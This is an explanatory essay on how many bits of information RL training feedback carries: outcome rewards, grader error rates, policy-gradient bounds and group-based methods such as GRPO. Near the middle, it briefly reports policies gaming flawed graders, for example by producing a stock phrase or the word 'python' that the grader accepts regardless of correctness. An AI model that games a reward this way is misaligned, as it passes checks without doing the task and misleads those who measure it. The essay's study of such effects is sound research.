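# Estimating how much information training feedback carries: outcome rewards, step scores, rubrics and written critiques

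## What is counted when feedback is measured in bits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For language models, the task is often a maths problem or a piece of code, and the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests. An *episode*, or attempt, is one complete response to one problem, together with the feedback on it. The *policy* is the model as it stands during the attempt, which gives every possible response to a problem some probability. The *reward* is the score. In the simplest case, the grader gives it once, at the end, as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A grader can also score each step, mark the response against a list of criteria, or write a paragraph about what went wrong.

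Several researchers have tried to estimate how many bits such feedback carries, for different purposes. Some want to compare training methods. The essay *bits per sample* multiplies the samples a method gets from a unit of computation by the bits in each sample, and finds that reinforcement learning is behind ordinary text prediction on both factors for most of training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares the training signal with the size of the model. If GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, or 30 trillion bits, and learned from about ten trillion tokens of text, it has about 3 bits of weights for every token. Others want to know how many parameters a training run needs to update, as in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of training with small add-on matrices. Some also draw conclusions about how closely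 training can shape a model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports the argument that so few bits can only bring out behaviour the model had before reinforcement learning.

Each of these arguments depends on what the bits measure, what the information is about, and who it is for, and these differ between some of the arguments.

### Entropy and mutual information

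Suppose a grader scores a model's responses on presentation only. The grader may or may not require each of units, shown working, and simplified fractions, which gives eight possible reward functions (rules that turn a response into a score). Assume all eight are equally likely.

An *entropy* of 3 bits means that three yes-or-no questions would settle which one the grader has. In general, the entropy of an unknown X is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) interprets this as the number of bits one expects to need to identify X. A result that is certain beforehand has zero entropy, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit.

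Now the model submits an attempt that shows the working and simplifies the fraction but leaves out the units. Four of the eight candidate reward functions pass it, so either verdict leaves four candidates and reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. The average uncertainty left after seeing the feedback Y is the *conditional entropy* H(X | Y), and the average reduction is the *mutual information*, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). The verdict therefore carries 1 bit about the reward function. If the grader instead writes "Units are compulsory, working and simplified fractions are not", only one candidate remains, so the critique carries all 3 bits.

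Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y | X), the initial uncertainty about the feedback minus the uncertainty that remains once the target is known. This form is easier to use when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader records the wrong verdict at random 11 per cent of the time. Pass and fail are still equally likely, so the verdict still has an entropy of 1 bit, but half a bit of that is noise from the grader and only the other half is information about the reward function.

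Striking out candidates is the limiting case of a more general way of updating. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a piece of feedback as a choice c that a person makes from a set of options, where the person tends to pick whatever does well under the true reward function r. The options might be two robot trajectories, or all the sentences the person could have uttered. A "grounding function" ψ translates each option into behaviour that r can score, and the probability of the choice is

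P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

with the sum running over every option c′. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As β grows, a reward function survives only if no other option would have scored higher under it, which is elimination again. For reward functions that are linear in a few features, a comparison of two trajectories cuts the space of candidates in half. That amounts to 1 bit if the learner's belief lay evenly on both sides of the cut, and to less if it did not.

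In this formula, the information in a written comment depends on the set of options, which is everything the critic could have written. For example, a robot could satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that, so the instruction is evidence that they want something else. The information also depends on what the learner already knows. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot ask for whichever type of feedback had the largest expected information gain about r. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later.

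### Five quantities with the same unit

The grader's sentence about units has 63 characters, so at 8 bits per character its *length* is 504 bits. That is how much space it takes up in a file, which has little to do with learning.

Most of those characters are predictable from the ones before. Thinking Machines put the loss of a language model on typical text at around 1 bit per token. The sentence has about a dozen tokens, so its *entropy* is roughly 12 bits, and a receiver with a good language model could recover it from about that many. The entropy that matters here is conditional on the policy, the training history and the attempt itself, because anything that follows from those adds no information. For example, a comment on an answer without units is fairly likely to mention units, so the mention adds less information than it would if it were unexpected.

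If the target is the reward function, 3 of the 12 bits are *mutual information with the target*. The other 9 encode the grader's phrasing, such as the choice of "are compulsory" over "must have", which gives the model no information about what earns a pass.

*Usable information* is the part of the feedback's information that a learner with limited computation can turn into better predictions. A model that cannot determine which quantities in its own answer need units gets less than 3 bits from the sentence, even though the sentence fully identifies the reward function.

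*Retained information* is the information from feedback that the change in the weights preserves after training. A small update on one comment may barely change the model's probabilities. Lu and colleagues point out that any learning agent with bounded memory cannot keep everything its history reveals, so the designer has to decide what it should keep.

### Which quantities bound which

Write T for the target, K for the policy and the training history, A for the attempt, F for the feedback and W for the weights after the update. Then

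average length of F ≥ H(F | A, K) ≥ I(F; T | A, K).

The first inequality holds because no decodable code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. The second holds because mutual information is this entropy minus the uncertainty about F that remains once T is known, and that uncertainty, which comes from noise and wording, cannot be negative.

The *chain rule* extends the count to several messages:

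I(F₁, F₂; T) = I(F₁; T) + I(F₂; T | F₁).

Each message counts only for the information it adds to earlier ones. Suppose the model follows its attempt without units with a second that omits both units and working. The second attempt passes under two of the eight reward functions, so its verdict alone carries 0.81 bits. Adding this to the 1 bit from the first verdict gives 1.81 bits, which is too high because the verdicts overlap. If the first attempt failed, units are required and the second must also fail, so its verdict adds nothing. If the first attempt passed, the second has a 50% chance of passing, so its verdict adds 1 bit. These two cases are equally likely, so the second verdict adds half a bit on average, and the correct total is 1.5 bits.

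The *data processing inequality* concerns what happens afterwards. If an algorithm produces Z from Y alone, perhaps with some unrelated randomness, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. A training update is such an algorithm. It works from the policy, the attempt and the feedback, and so

I(W; T | K) ≤ I(A, F; T | K) = I(A; T | K) + I(F; T | A, K).

The inequality means that the weights cannot retain more information about the target than the attempt and the feedback together provide. *sft v rl* (2025), an essay built around a toy model, assumes that the attempt is independent of the target, which removes the term I(A; T | K) and leaves the feedback as the only source. The essay uses the inequality to explain why a gradient, the list of adjustments to the weights, need not carry much information even though it is a very long vector. Given the policy and the attempt, only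 the reward varies with the target, and multiplying a long vector by that one number adds no information about T beyond what the reward carries.

Usable information does not fit into this ordering. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it relative to a set V of predictors that the learner is able to run. Let H_V(T | F) be the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves on T after seeing F, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Let H_V(T) be the same without F. Then the usable information is

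I_V(F → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | F).

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it does not, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. In the paper's example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they contain almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting them adds no information in Shannon's sense but greatly increases the usable information. The measure also depends on which variable is being predicted from which, because some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert.

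Usable information is often no greater than mutual information, and never is when the learner's best forecast without feedback is already the true prior. When that forecast differs from the prior, usable information can be greater. Suppose the target is +10 or −10 with even odds, and V contains only bell curves of one fixed width. Feedback that reveals the sign carries 1 bit of mutual information. With the width that Xu and colleagues use in one of their special cases, it carries about 144 bits of usable information, because the best forecast V allows without feedback is so poor. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the figure can even be negative for a single message, which means that the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. Because usable information depends on which predictors are allowed, anyone who quotes it has to specify them.

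### The answer depends on the target

The grader's verdict on the attempt without units, and the sentence of critique, give different counts for different questions:

| Target | Bits to begin with | From the verdict | From the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reward function | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Whether units are compulsory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether working is compulsory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The numerical answer to the problem | depends on the model | 0 | 0 |

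A pass-or-fail result is as good as a written explanation in the second row and worthless in the third. None of these numbers is the "real" information content of the feedback.

The number of bits can depend greatly on what is counted. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much one learns about an environment from being told which policy is optimal in it. With n states, m actions, a uniform prior over environments and any reward that is not constant, the answer is exactly n log m bits. An environment with three states and two actions allows eight deterministic policies, each optimal in an eighth of all possible environments, so the optimal policy carries 3 bits. A full description of the same environment takes twelve continuous probabilities, which would require infinitely many bits to state exactly.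 Lu and colleagues build their account of learning on this gap. They advise the designer to pick a "learning target" that needs only a modest number of bits and still supports a policy close to the best one. They treat bits as a means to reward, and how much a given bit increases reward is a separate question.

Published counts for outcome rewards also differ in what the information is about. Thinking Machines measures information about the unknown reward function, while *sft v rl* measures information about the correct answer to the problem. Both set a ceiling of about 1 bit for a binary verdict, so the difference is easy to overlook. But a grader who checks answers against a key applies the same reward function to every problem, so a learner can finish learning it, whereas each new problem has its own correct answer.

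### The ideal reasoner

The choice between those two targets leads to a puzzle, because by Shannon's count a correctness reward in mathematics should be nearly useless. The answer to a well-posed maths problem follows from the problem, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would give it probability 1 from the start. For that reasoner the answer's entropy is zero, and a verdict on any attempt carries zero bits about it. The reasoner could still learn the grader's conventions, for instance that the final answer has to appear in a box, but after a handful of verdicts it would know those too and could predict every mark.

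Yet training on outcome rewards works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes models going from barely managing a task to performing it near-perfectly within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, often on a bare pass or fail. Thinking Machines rewarded only correct answers in their maths experiments, and the models began to backtrack and check their own work.

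*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a wider setting. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from no human games, only from the rules and a training algorithm, both of which are short to write down. By the standard measures its weights hold almost no information, since deterministic computation cannot add any, yet it plays at a superhuman level. The same problem arises when mathematicians derive theorems from axioms. Finzi and colleagues conclude that information depends on the observer. They propose *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data into its weights, as distinct from content that merely looks random to that learner. They note that a high value does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

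For rewards, too, the uncertainty measured in bits seems to be the learner's rather than a property of mathematics.

The toy model in *sft v rl* draws the correct answer at random. Arithmetic doesn't work that way, but the assumption fairly describes the uncertainty of a model that cannot yet do the sum. The toy model also assumes that the attempt is independent of the answer, which is harder to justify. If a model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, its attempts are evidence about the answer even before they are graded. That evidence is the term I(A; T | K) above, and an estimate of the information added by *feedback* should exclude it.

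People often use the pass rate, the probability that the current policy earns the reward on a given problem, to estimate the learner's uncertainty about the verdict. This is reasonable if the learner cannot judge its own work. But a learner that can often recognise its wrong answers could partly predict the verdict from its attempt, so the pass rate alone overstates how much information the verdict adds.

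### From the definitions to an estimate

Suppose a model solves an equation in ten steps. Steps 1 to 3 are correct. In step 4, it expands −2(x − 5) as −2x − 10 instead of −2x + 10. Steps 5 to 10 follow correctly from that line, so the final answer is wrong. Estimating the information in a piece of feedback on this solution takes five operations, in this order.

1. **Name the target.** It could be whether the final answer is right, where the first error lies, what the correct line would be, or how to handle a minus sign in front of a bracket in general. A fail settles whether the answer is right. If all ten steps are then equally suspect, log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, are still missing about where the error lies.
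2. **Condition on what the learner already has**, which means the policy, the earlier training and the attempt. If the model fails this problem 99 times in 100, one more fail carries very little.
3. **Remove repetition.** A low score for step 4, a missed criterion about signs and the comment "wrong sign in step 4" overlap heavily, and by the chain rule each counts only for what the others leave open.
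4. **Subtract noise.** A grader sometimes marks a correct step as wrong, and a critic has many ways to word the same remark. Both raise the entropy of the feedback without adding anything about the target.
5. **Check what training absorbed.** The first four operations give at most the information on offer. To find out what the weights kept, one has to test the trained model, for example on fresh equations with a minus sign in front of a bracket.

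## Binary outcome rewards

A single pass or fail at the end of an attempt is the easiest feedback to put a number on, because its information cannot exceed the entropy of the verdict. If the model passes a problem with probability p, that entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here −log₂ p is the surprise of a pass, and −log₂(1 − p) is the surprise of a fail. The formula weights each surprise by the probability of that outcome.

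| Pass rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A verdict carries at least 0.88 bits at any pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7, so a trainer who picks problems by difficulty need not hit 0.5 exactly. Below 0.1, the entropy falls almost in proportion to the pass rate. The entropy curve is symmetric around a pass rate of 0.5, so a model that passes 99 per cent of the time gets the same 0.08 bits per attempt as one that passes 1 per cent. Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that this could hamper training for the very high reliability that many practical uses require.

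### From the verdict to the weights

John Schulman's argument for Thinking Machines, from September 2025, concerns the update to the weights rather than the verdict itself. A policy-gradient method works out the direction in weight space that would make the attempt more likely, S = ∇ log p(attempt), and moves along it by an amount proportional to the advantage, Adv. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward on that problem. The update is therefore G = S · Adv. Schulman asks how much G can reveal about the unknown reward function R, given the current policy and the training history:

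I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv).

The argument has four steps:

1. The model samples the attempt from its own probabilities, and S follows from the attempt and the current weights. Given the history, S is therefore independent of R.
2. The algorithm computes G from S and Adv alone. By the data processing inequality, G has no more information about R than the pair has. This is the inequality on the left.
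3. The chain rule splits the pair's information into a part from S and a part that Adv adds. The part from S is zero, which gives the equality in the middle.
4. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the rest is at most H(Adv). If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits. With a pass or fail and a fixed baseline there are two values, and the limit is 1 bit.

The number of weights and the length of the attempt don't appear in the result. In the toy model of *sft v rl*, the correct answer is equally likely to be any of V symbols, so the verdict on one guess carries h(1/V) bits, which is 0.011 bits for a thousand symbols.

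Schulman presents the result as an upper bound. If the starting policy never earns a reward, the advantage is always the same, so its entropy is zero and the model learns nothing, whatever log₂ B is. He also restricts the claim to policy gradients. A model-based algorithm, which trains the learner to predict what it will observe, might get much more information from the same episode.

The first step also requires that the attempt depend on R only through the history. This is true when a model writes out a maths solution in one go. It can fail when a coding agent runs some of the grader's tests during the attempt, because the test output affects what the agent writes next, and S then depends on R too.

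For one of their maths runs, Thinking Machines multiply about 10,000 problems by 32 attempts each and, assuming 1 bit per attempt, get 320,000 bits. If the pass rate were 0.1 on every problem, the maximum would be about 150,000 bits, and if it were 0.01, about 26,000. These totals still count each attempt as new information, although repeated attempts at the same problem provide some of the same information.

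### Verdicts and labels

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares h(p) with the information in a supervised label, which shows the model the correct answer. If the model gave that answer probability p, the label carries −log₂ p bits. At a pass rate of 0.1, the label carries 3.3 bits and the pass/fail verdict 0.47. For a model that picks one token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the label carries 16.6 bits and the verdict about 0.0002.

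On average, a label carries at least as much information as a verdict, because anyone who has the label can work out the verdict. Drawn on an ordinary axis, the two curves cross at p = 0.5, and h(p) is the higher one for larger p. This doesn't mean the verdict carries more, because −log₂ p is the surprise of one particular label, while h(p) is an average over both verdicts. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The label carries 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.3 bits the tenth time, which averages 0.47 bits, the same as the entropy of a verdict. With more than two possible answers, the label usually carries more than the verdict.

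Patel then redraws the graph with the pass rate on a logarithmic axis, because a model needs about as much computation to go from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An ordinary axis would squeeze all of that early progress into the left edge. On the logarithmic axis, verdicts carry nearly as much information as labels only in a narrow strip at the end of training. He concludes that reinforcement learning needs another method, such as pretraining, to raise the pass rate first, and problems that get harder as the model improves.

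The reasoning behind the choice of axis has a weak step. Patel uses the power laws that describe pretraining to conclude that each tenfold increase in pass rate takes the same amount of computation. But if the pass rate grew as a power of computation, each further tenfold increase would multiply the total computation by a constant, so later increases would require more computation than earlier ones. More of the training would then happen at high pass rates, where verdicts carry more information. The numbers at each pass rate still hold, but the claim about what share of training a model spends at each one is much less certain.

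### Bits per generated token

Ord divides the information in the verdict by the length of the attempt. For pretraining, he starts from the size of the vocabulary, since picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The next token carries about 11 bits for a model that has learned how common each token is, and about 3 bits for a model well into pretraining.

In reinforcement learning with binary outcome rewards, a whole attempt receives a single pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most 1 bit of information. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, so the reward carries less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks, Ord uses figures from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens per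 task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens were output. If so, training on such tasks would give less than 1 bit per million generated tokens.

This figure assumes a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of 50 per cent, where the verdict's entropy is highest. At 10 per cent, the ceiling would be 0.47 bits. The million tokens are the least certain part of the estimate, and if that number is off by a factor of ten, the answer is too. Ord was estimating what frontier training would look like, because the large AI companies do not usually publish the length of their training episodes.

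Ord also says that reinforcement learning offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. That assumes generating a token takes about as many computing resources as training on one, which favors reinforcement learning because generation uses hardware less efficiently. The ratio also compares bits about the next word of a web page with bits about success at a task. Ord calls the information figures for both methods ceilings and says that a higher ceiling does not guarantee more learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count but argues that a few well-targeted bits can be enough.

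### Rare successes

*sft v rl* reports an objection from Rishabh Agarwal, who argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. This is right for a single verdict. At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits, so "at most 1 bit per attempt" is false if it means every individual attempt.

The limit applies to the average. If a model makes one attempt at each of a thousand problems, each with a pass rate of 0.001, it succeeds once on average. That success carries 10 bits, and the 999 failures together add 1.4 bits. The total is 11.4 bits, or 0.011 bits per attempt. An estimate that counts the 10 bits from the success also has to include the failures.

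A plain policy gradient weights a very rare success only slightly more than a moderately rare one. With the pass rate p as the baseline, a success has an advantage of 1 − p, which is 0.999 for a one-in-a-thousand success and 0.9 for a one-in-ten success. The rarer success carries three times as many bits, but its advantage is only 11 per cent larger.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares standard reinforcement learning with supervised training. Standard reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the pass rate, ∇p, whereas training to maximise the log-probability of a correct answer follows ∇ log p = ∇p / p, which gives rare successes more weight. The paper's method, MaxRL, approximates the second gradient by averaging over only the successful attempts at each problem, where the standard method divides by the number of all attempts. If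 one attempt in a thousand succeeds, its gradient counts a thousand times as much as under the standard method.

One experiment compared three training methods on ImageNet image classification, where labels and verdicts are both available. The standard method, REINFORCE, made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with 1,024 guesses per image. Ordinary training on the labels improved steadily. Both results are what the bit counts suggest. But MaxRL came close to label training once it had enough guesses, although it learns from the same sparse successes as REINFORCE and also makes no update when every guess is wrong. Since MaxRL had no richer feedback, a shortage of bits in the verdicts cannot fully explain REINFORCE's failure.

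A correct example from an expert can carry much more information than a binary reward. Suppose a problem has 1,024 possible responses, 16 of them correct, and the learner has no idea which. An expert who shows the learner one correct response, picked at random, provides log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 16 = 6 bits about which responses are correct. More generally, *sft v rl* proves under similar symmetry assumptions that the example carries log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the chance that a random attempt would have succeeded. A learner that samples its own attempts needs about 64 to find a correct one, and the reward for each attempt provides around a tenth of a bit. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts is therefore still subject to the limit on binary rewards, even though each training example looks just like an expert's.

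The length of the expert's solution does not affect log₂(1/p). *sft v rl* summarises a debate in which Ahmad Beirami made this point, arguing that 1 bit should be compared with log₂(1/p) bits, not with one bit per token. A long worked solution contains many more bits, but if the goal is to learn what earns a pass, most of them describe how the expert writes.

When the pass rate is exactly zero, only the expert can help. In the mathematical model of training in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a policy that starts with no chance of a correct answer never gains one, because it never produces a success for the update to reinforce.

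### Averaging over problems

Most training sets mix easy and hard problems, so h should be computed for each problem and then averaged. Suppose a model always passes half the problems and always fails the other half. Every problem's verdict is certain, so the average is 0 bits. Applying h to the average pass rate of 0.5 would incorrectly give 1 bit.

Because the entropy curve is concave, averaging the pass rates before computing entropy can only overstate the result. In a less extreme case, the model never solves 40 out of 100 problems, always solves 30, solves 20 with probability 0.1 and solves 10 with probability 0.5. The average pass rate is 0.37, and h(0.37) is 0.95 bits. Computing the entropy of each problem and then averaging gives 0.19 bits. Over 320,000 attempts spread evenly across the problems, the first calculation gives 304,000 bits and the second, which is correct, gives 62,000.

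When a model always passes or always fails a problem, the reward always equals the pass rate on that problem. If a policy gradient uses that pass rate as its baseline, the advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The first verdict on each problem could still be useful to a learner that kept a record of its own abilities, because the record may not yet include how it does on that problem.

### Ignoring what the attempt shows

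h(p) overstates how much information the verdict adds when the learner can spot some of its own mistakes. Suppose 40 of every 100 programs that a model writes contain a syntax error that the model could find by rereading, and 30 of the other 60 pass the tests. The pass rate is 0.3, and h(0.3) is 0.88 bits. The model can predict the verdicts on the 40 broken programs, so they carry no information. If it can't predict the other 60 better than chance, they carry 1 bit each. The average entropy of the verdict given the program is therefore 0.6 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits were already available from the program itself.

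The uncertainty is higher than h(p) for some attempts, as it is here for the 60 programs without a syntax error. Its average cannot exceed h(p), provided p is also the probability that the learner would have given to a pass beforehand. The last step of Schulman's derivation replaces the entropy of the advantage given S with H(Adv), which gives a valid upper bound but is too high as an estimate. *sft v rl* instead bounds the information by H(r | τ), the entropy of the reward r given the attempt τ. Conditioning on the attempt makes no difference in the paper's toy model, because every guess is equally likely to be right.

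### Grader errors

Let f₊ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (its false-positive rate) and f₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects (its false-negative rate). The grader then passes a fraction q = p(1 − f₋) + (1 − p)f₊ of all attempts, and a verdict's information about whether the answer is really correct is

h(q) − p · h(f₋) − (1 − p) · h(f₊).

The last two terms remove the noise from the grader's mistakes. At a pass rate of 0.5 with 10 per cent errors in both directions, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. On harder problems the loss is greater:

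| Pass rate | No errors | Rejects 10% of correct answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | 0.0099 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 |

When almost every answer is wrong, accepting wrong answers loses far more information than rejecting correct ones, because most passes are then mistakes. Errors can also make the verdicts look more informative than they are. At a pass rate of 0.01, errors in both directions raise the entropy of the verdict from 0.08 to 0.49 bits, while the information it carries about correctness falls from 0.08 to 0.025 bits. Using the entropy of the recorded rewards as an estimate of that information would overstate it by a factor of about 20.

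Real graders make errors of this size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of graders. In one study, a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 problem set rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. At a pass rate of 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 bits for the checker's verdict and 0.20 bits for the judge's.

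A published error rate may need converting before it goes into the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, whereas f₋ is a share of the correct answers. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, 38 per cent corresponds to an f₋ of about 0.6 when the model's real pass rate is 0.5, and about 0.07 when it is 0.9.

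Rad and colleagues study how such errors affect training. In their model of a policy-gradient method that normalises rewards within a group of attempts, the pass rate p changes at the rate

η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)², with J = 1 − f₊ − f₋,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the policy improves, and errors slow it down without lowering the accuracy that it eventually reaches. If J is zero, it drifts. If J is negative, it gets steadily worse. They trained a small model to write Python under graders with different amounts of artificial noise, and its accuracy on new problems changed direction where J crosses zero.

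The bit count is zero when J is zero, because the verdict then carries no information about correctness, but it does not depend on J's sign. At a pass rate of 0.5, a grader that is wrong nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits, the same as one that is right nine times in ten. A learner that knew the grader was usually wrong could reverse every verdict, but a policy gradient uses the verdicts unchanged.

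Training can also keep most of its benefit when noise removes most of the information from the rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. At a pass rate of 0.5, a verdict then carries 0.03 bits of information about correctness. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in some of its own maths experiments because pretraining had already improved their maths, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. The Qwen result may therefore overstate how well training works with noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, or when a penalty keeps the policy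 close to its starting point.

All these calculations assume that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and note that real graders violate it, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. A policy can learn to produce such a phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the grader accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean grader.

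Schulman's count would show no loss in that case, because it counts information about the reward function, and a grader that always accepts "python" applies its own reward function without any noise. The loss appears only when we count information about whether the answer is correct.

If the error rates are known, the trainer can correct for them. One of Cai and colleagues' two methods replaces each reward r with (r − f₊)/(1 − f₊ − f₋), which on average equals the true reward. With f₊ = 0.1 and f₋ = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14. The correction only changes the numbers assigned to the two verdicts, so by the data processing inequality it cannot restore information that the grader lost.

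Correcting for noise can still make a large difference. In a test where the false-negative rate depended on the format of the answer, a small Qwen model averaged 20.3 per cent on six maths benchmarks before training, 17.6 per cent after training on the noisy rewards, and 31.2 per cent after training with the correction. J was positive for every format, but this did not prevent the uncorrected run's score from falling.

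Error rates also differ between tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. As the theory predicts for a positive J, the share of false positives did not grow during training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on tasks that a check before training could have identified.

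Using an average error rate can underestimate the information in the rewards when the grader is more reliable on some tasks than on others. If half the tasks have a perfect grader and the other half have one that errs 20 per cent of the time in both directions, the average error is 10 per cent, which gives 0.53 bits at a pass rate of 0.5. A learner that knows which tasks have the reliable grader gets 0.64 bits on average.

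The grader's error rates can also change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without an answer key that caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. The grader rejected 49 per cent of the correct answers on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest. An error rate measured on a mixed test set before training would not have shown either effect, and would have been least accurate on the hard problems, where a verdict carries the fewest bits.

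## Repeated attempts at the same problem

Most current training methods collect many responses to each problem, and the verdicts on those responses carry overlapping information. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times and answers 42, 42, 17 and 42. If the grader fails the first 42, the other two must also fail, so their verdicts add nothing. If it passes the first 42, then 17 must be wrong. The four verdicts have only three possible outcomes: 42 is right, 17 is right, or neither is. Together they carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, less than the 4 bits that four independent verdicts could carry.

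### How a group becomes an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to a problem and compares each with the rest. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, defines a response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. Thinking Machines subtract the mean without dividing, which gives 0.75 and −0.25.

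When the baseline is the group mean, a response's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group. It can then take more than two values, so it can carry more than 1 bit. But all the advantages in the group are computed from G pass/fail rewards, so together they carry at most G bits.

The size of the update also depends on how the group splits. If k of the G responses pass, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update on that problem equals

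√(k(G − k)) / G · (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the average direction in weight space that makes the passing responses more likely, and s₋ is the same for the failing ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest for an even split and zero when all the responses pass or all fail. The result holds for pass-or-fail rewards and the first update after sampling, without the clipping and penalties that full systems add.

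### Groups that all pass or all fail

A group of G attempts is unanimous, meaning all pass or all fail, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. With eight attempts and a pass rate of 0.1, the probability is 43 per cent. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to Big-Math, using 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Groups of 8 would be unanimous on 44 per cent of the problems, groups of 16 on 32 per cent, and groups of 64 on 17 per cent. These figures include the 7.2 per cent of problems that the model solved on every attempt and the 4.0 per cent it never solved, for which the calculation treats groups of any size as unanimous.

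Those numbers describe one fixed model. *DAPO* found that the share of problems with only correct responses kept rising during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that about 5 per cent of groups were still unanimous after several measures to reduce them, in training a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. The share depends so much on the model, the problems and the stage of training that a figure from one run is not a reliable estimate for another.

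A group of attempts that all receive the same reward can still change the weights if the training objective includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 problems where all 512 attempts had passed or all had failed. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

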